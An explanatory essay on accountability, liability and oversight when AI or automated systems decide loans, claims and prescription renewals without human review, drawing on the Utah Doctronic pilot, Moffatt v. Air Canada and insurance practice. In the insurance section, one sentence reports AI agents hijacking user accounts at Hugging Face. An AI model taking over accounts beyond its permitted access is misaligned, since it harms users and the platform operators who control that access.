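Suppose a lender's system mistakenly refuses a woman's car loan application, and nobody at the lender saw the application first. She may want to know who caused the mistake, who owes her compensation, who has to explain it and who can correct it. People often call all of this accountability, but each question can have a different answer, and removing the reviewer affects some answers more than others.

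| | If an underwriter checked the file | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The people who built and ran the system, and the underwriter who missed its mistake | The people who built and ran the system |
| Who is legally liable? | Usually the lender | Usually the lender |
| Who has to explain it? | The lender, which can ask the underwriter | The lender, which has only its records |
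| Who can put it right? | Anyone at the lender with authority to approve the loan | The same people, if the lender still employs any |

Removing human review often has little effect on liability. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe has broken its contract whether a person or a program made the mistake. The effect is larger when liability depends on carelessness, because the injured person can no longer point to an employee who misread the file and must show that the firm was careless in how it built, tested or ran the system. Professional discipline changes most, because a program has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

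The duty to explain a decision still applies when nobody has reviewed it, but it becomes harder to meet. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the applicant was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

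### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't fully do either, so in his view nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes. He thought society would have to live with the gap or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

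The main objection is that firms choose to use these systems and can be held responsible for that choice. The insurer in the earlier example could measure that its checks let through 80 errors in every 10,000 decisions, decide that the savings were worth it, and set money aside for the customers affected, even if nobody there could have predicted that the system would miss a particular endorsement on a particular claim. Courts make a haulage company pay for crashes although it can't predict which of its lorries will crash. A firm that never measured its error rate has an even weaker excuse, because it could have done so.

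This objection deals with compensation better than with blame. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm a machine caused, but no individual deserves punishment. If a clinic tested its system thoroughly and the system still harmed a patient, it may be right to compensate her and punish nobody. The objection is also weaker when several firms each control part of the system. If one trained the model, another built the search and a third wrote the policy, each can blame the others, so the customer needs one firm that has to pay first.

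### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest person, even one who had little real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

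Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The driver had been streaming a television programme, so she was at fault too. But Uber had designed the job and had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Htin also describes social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

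Some reviewers deserve the blame they get. The lawyers whom courts punished for invented citations could have looked up each case in minutes. The four conditions for meaningful review are a good test of whether blame is fair. The reviewer must have had the information, time, competence and authority to stop the mistake.

Laws that require a doctor's signature can shift liability onto doctors without giving them more control. A doctor who has a minute for each prescription renewal can't check the patient's history, but is still the prescriber if the drug does harm. Disagreeing with the AI is also risky. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. Doctors who expect this may approve whatever the AI recommends, which would make their review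 worth very little.

A clinic could agree to pay any damages itself unless the reviewer was careless. Some doctors might then review less carefully, but the clinic could detect this by planting known errors in their review queues.

### Who answers for a renewal in Utah

In the earlier invented case, a patient's kidneys are failing, but she doesn't know about the blood test that shows it and Doctronic's system has no record of it. Suppose the pilot has reached its third phase, in which doctors check only a sample, and the system renews her metformin without review. Nonalgorithmic's summary of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article lists five parties that share responsibility: the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient.

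Doctronic is the easiest to hold liable. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system and leaves patients' legal remedies intact. Doctronic must also protect the office and the licensing division against claims that arise from its work.

Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, a licensed doctor is the named prescriber "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and each renewal counts as that doctor's practice of medicine. The patient can therefore try to sue a doctor who may never have heard of her. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named, but only if they don't deal directly with a patient or another health care provider. That condition makes sense, because a doctor who talks to the patient is practising in the ordinary way, but it also gives doctors who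 are worried about discipline a reason to avoid that contact.

The state approved the pilot, receives monthly reports and can change or cancel it. The medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended, but the Utah Department of Commerce says the board has only an advisory role. A patient would probably struggle to sue the state, because Utah law gives it broad immunity for decisions to grant licences and similar approvals. State officials answer mainly to the legislature and voters.

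Once doctors stop checking each renewal, the pharmacist is the last professional to see it before the patient takes the drug. The pharmacist can still refer it to a doctor, but may not have access to the kidney test. If the pharmacist gets the blame, they have only replaced the doctor as the person held responsible for an AI error they had little power to prevent.

The patient answered every question truthfully. She would have to cover Doctronic's costs only if the claim arose from a material breach of the terms or from information she knew was false or seriously incomplete.

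### What the terms of service limit

The company's terms differ in important ways from the critics' account of them:

| | As Nonalgorithmic reports the critics' account | In the terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient relationship | Denied | Exists between the patient and the named doctor |
| Damages | Capped | Limited to the amount of the liability insurance, with no punitive or indirect damages |
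| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Individual arbitration, except for small claims and some court orders, with 30 days to opt out |

The critics may have relied on older or more general wording. Doctronic (2024) denied any professional relationship with users in the terms it published that March, and warned that the service was "often wrong". The free chatbot's terms still include a similar denial and cap damages at $200 or the amount the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. But Doctronic had added the more generous provisions for Utah by June 2026, before the article appeared at the end of August.

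The critics are right that the terms make it harder to sue. Arbitration takes place in private, without a jury, and patients can't bring a claim as a group. Few people will post a letter to San Francisco within 30 days to opt out of a clause they probably haven't read. If a fault does $300 of harm to each of 1,000 patients, hardly any will find it worthwhile to bring a case alone.

The critics are also right about medical records, because Utah excused Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to create, keep and provide them. The agreement requires a log of every decision point but doesn't guarantee the patient a copy. Federal privacy law may still entitle her to some of what the company holds.

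Damages stop at the limits of the insurance, so the size of the policy matters. Company officials say they have a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The agreement with the state sets no minimum coverage. One faulty rule in a program can injure 100 patients in the same way, which a careless doctor rarely does. Suppose that happens, the losses average $50,000 per patient, and the policy pays at most $3 million a year. The losses would total $5 million, so the patients would recover 60% of them if the limit applies to all their claims together.

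A court might refuse to enforce some of these limits, and the terms don't apply them to liability that a company can't legally limit. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the rules on liability and malpractice for AI in care decisions as "not yet fully settled".

### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small claims tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow applications after travel.

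Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

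The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned bad advice rather than an automated decision. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a language model that refuses a claim, because the firm has given it more power. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, whereas a customer who receives only a refusal letter has much less evidence to show a tribunal.

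### How much care is reasonable?

The tribunal didn't have to decide exactly what Air Canada should have done to check its chatbot. American courts sometimes approach that question with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

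*B* < *P* × *L*.

The Utah section uses a version of this formula to test whether a review is worth its cost. It adds the detection rate because a review prevents only the errors it catches.

Suppose one in 1,000 prescription renewals is wrong, and each wrong renewal does $50,000 of harm on average. The expected loss is then $50 per renewal. A company could have a doctor read what the chatbot collected, or have software fetch the patient's latest blood tests and apply a fixed rule to them.

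| Precaution | Cost per renewal | Errors it catches | Loss it prevents per renewal | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's review alone | $5 | 60% | $30 | Yes |
| Blood test rule alone | $1 | 80% | $40 | Yes |
| Doctor's review added to the rule | $5 | 60% of the rest | $6 | Yes, just |
| The same, if the doctor tends to miss what the rule misses | $5 | 20% of the rest | $2 | No |

Whether a company is negligent if it stops having a doctor review cases therefore depends on what else it does. If it has the $1 rule in place, a court might find that the review adds too little to be required. A company without the rule could be negligent even if its doctors reviewed every case.

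Htin points out that the formula is hard to apply to AI. If a hospital uses a system because it sees patterns in scans that doctors can't, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its findings. This problem is less serious for retrieval decisions, since a person can read the clause or test result the system should have used. Courts may also reason backwards from the accident and assume someone must have been careless. That risk is a good reason for a firm to record, before it removes reviewers, what errors it expected and why it chose its precautions.

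In malpractice cases, American courts usually ask what a competent doctor would have done instead of calculating costs. If most clinics let AI renew routine prescriptions without human review, that could become the accepted standard. In other fields, following common practice is a weaker defence. Judge Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be liable for not carrying radios, even though few tugs had them.

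### Insurers and AI exclusions

Liability insurance could give firms another reason to be careful. Htin argues that a firm will adopt a precaution if it costs less than it saves in premiums, and that insurers can spot patterns across accidents that individual firms might miss or hide. But this works only if insurers will cover the risk.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. Insurers can price a steady flow of unrelated errors, but they fear a single faulty model that produces thousands of claims at once.

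Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience said in Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) that many insurers had "really tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's AI agents hijacked user accounts at the software platform Hugging Face. She expects AI amendments to policies to keep changing. Insurers became more cautious even though average cyber insurance prices worldwide had fallen for 13 quarters in a row, which usually means insurers are competing to offer more.

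A firm that removes its reviewers should check that its insurance still covers the decisions they used to make. Otherwise a patient or customer could win in court and find that a small company can't pay. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of insurance that names the AI system, which Utah's agreement does not do. Some specialist AI policies pay out if a system performs worse than the insurer expected. The insurer and the firm must first agree on how to measure errors, which is useful in itself.

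### What has to replace the reviewer

A named executive in the firm has to be responsible for the system as a whole. That person can't know about each decision, but can decide how much the system may do alone and what error rate is acceptable. The executive also needs the power to switch the system off and the budget to test it. Otherwise, the firm has only found someone more senior to blame for errors they couldn't prevent.

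The firm also needs logs to reconstruct any decision, like those described for lenders, and must keep them long enough for an injured person to use them. In Utah, patients generally have two years after discovering an injury to sue for malpractice, and at most four years after the mistake. If the firm deletes its logs after 12 months, they may be gone before a patient knows she needs them. The firm can't rely on rerunning the case later, because the supplier may have retired the model.

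The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives firms a stronger reason to keep such records. A court can presume that a defective AI system caused an injury if technical complexity makes this too hard for the victim to prove. Htin notes that the developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs. The directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone whose only loss is a refused loan.

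People can't challenge a decision they don't understand. Before patients start, Doctronic tells them that they are dealing with an AI and explains how to complain to the state. When a decision goes against them, people also need to know which facts the system relied on, as the car loan example showed. An appeal should go to someone who can look beyond the original file and change the decision.

Correcting a decision doesn't undo the harm it did in the meantime. A firm could pay for that harm without making customers prove it was careless. If an insurer issues 10,000 decisions and 80 are wrong, each costing the customer $500, full compensation comes to $40,000, or $4 per decision, which may be less than a review would cost. Htin objects that liability without fault discourages innovation, especially by developers who can't foresee how others will use their models. The objection is weaker for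 an insurer or lender that chose how to use the model, measured its errors and kept the savings.

Most of this still depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Suppose a fault causes an insurer to wrongly refuse 50 claims. If 10% of the customers appeal, the insurer will correct about five of the 50 refusals. If only 0.2% appeal, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege, there is a 90% chance that none of the 50 customers will.

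The insurer can do better by treating each successful appeal as a sign that other customers may have the same problem. If it finds that the search missed an endorsement, it can use its logs to list every claim where that endorsement was on the policy but not among the retrieved documents, and pay them all without waiting for complaints. This works only after someone appeals. Even at the 10% rate, a fault that affects five people has a 59% chance of producing no appeals, so the insurer also has to check random samples of uncontested refusals.
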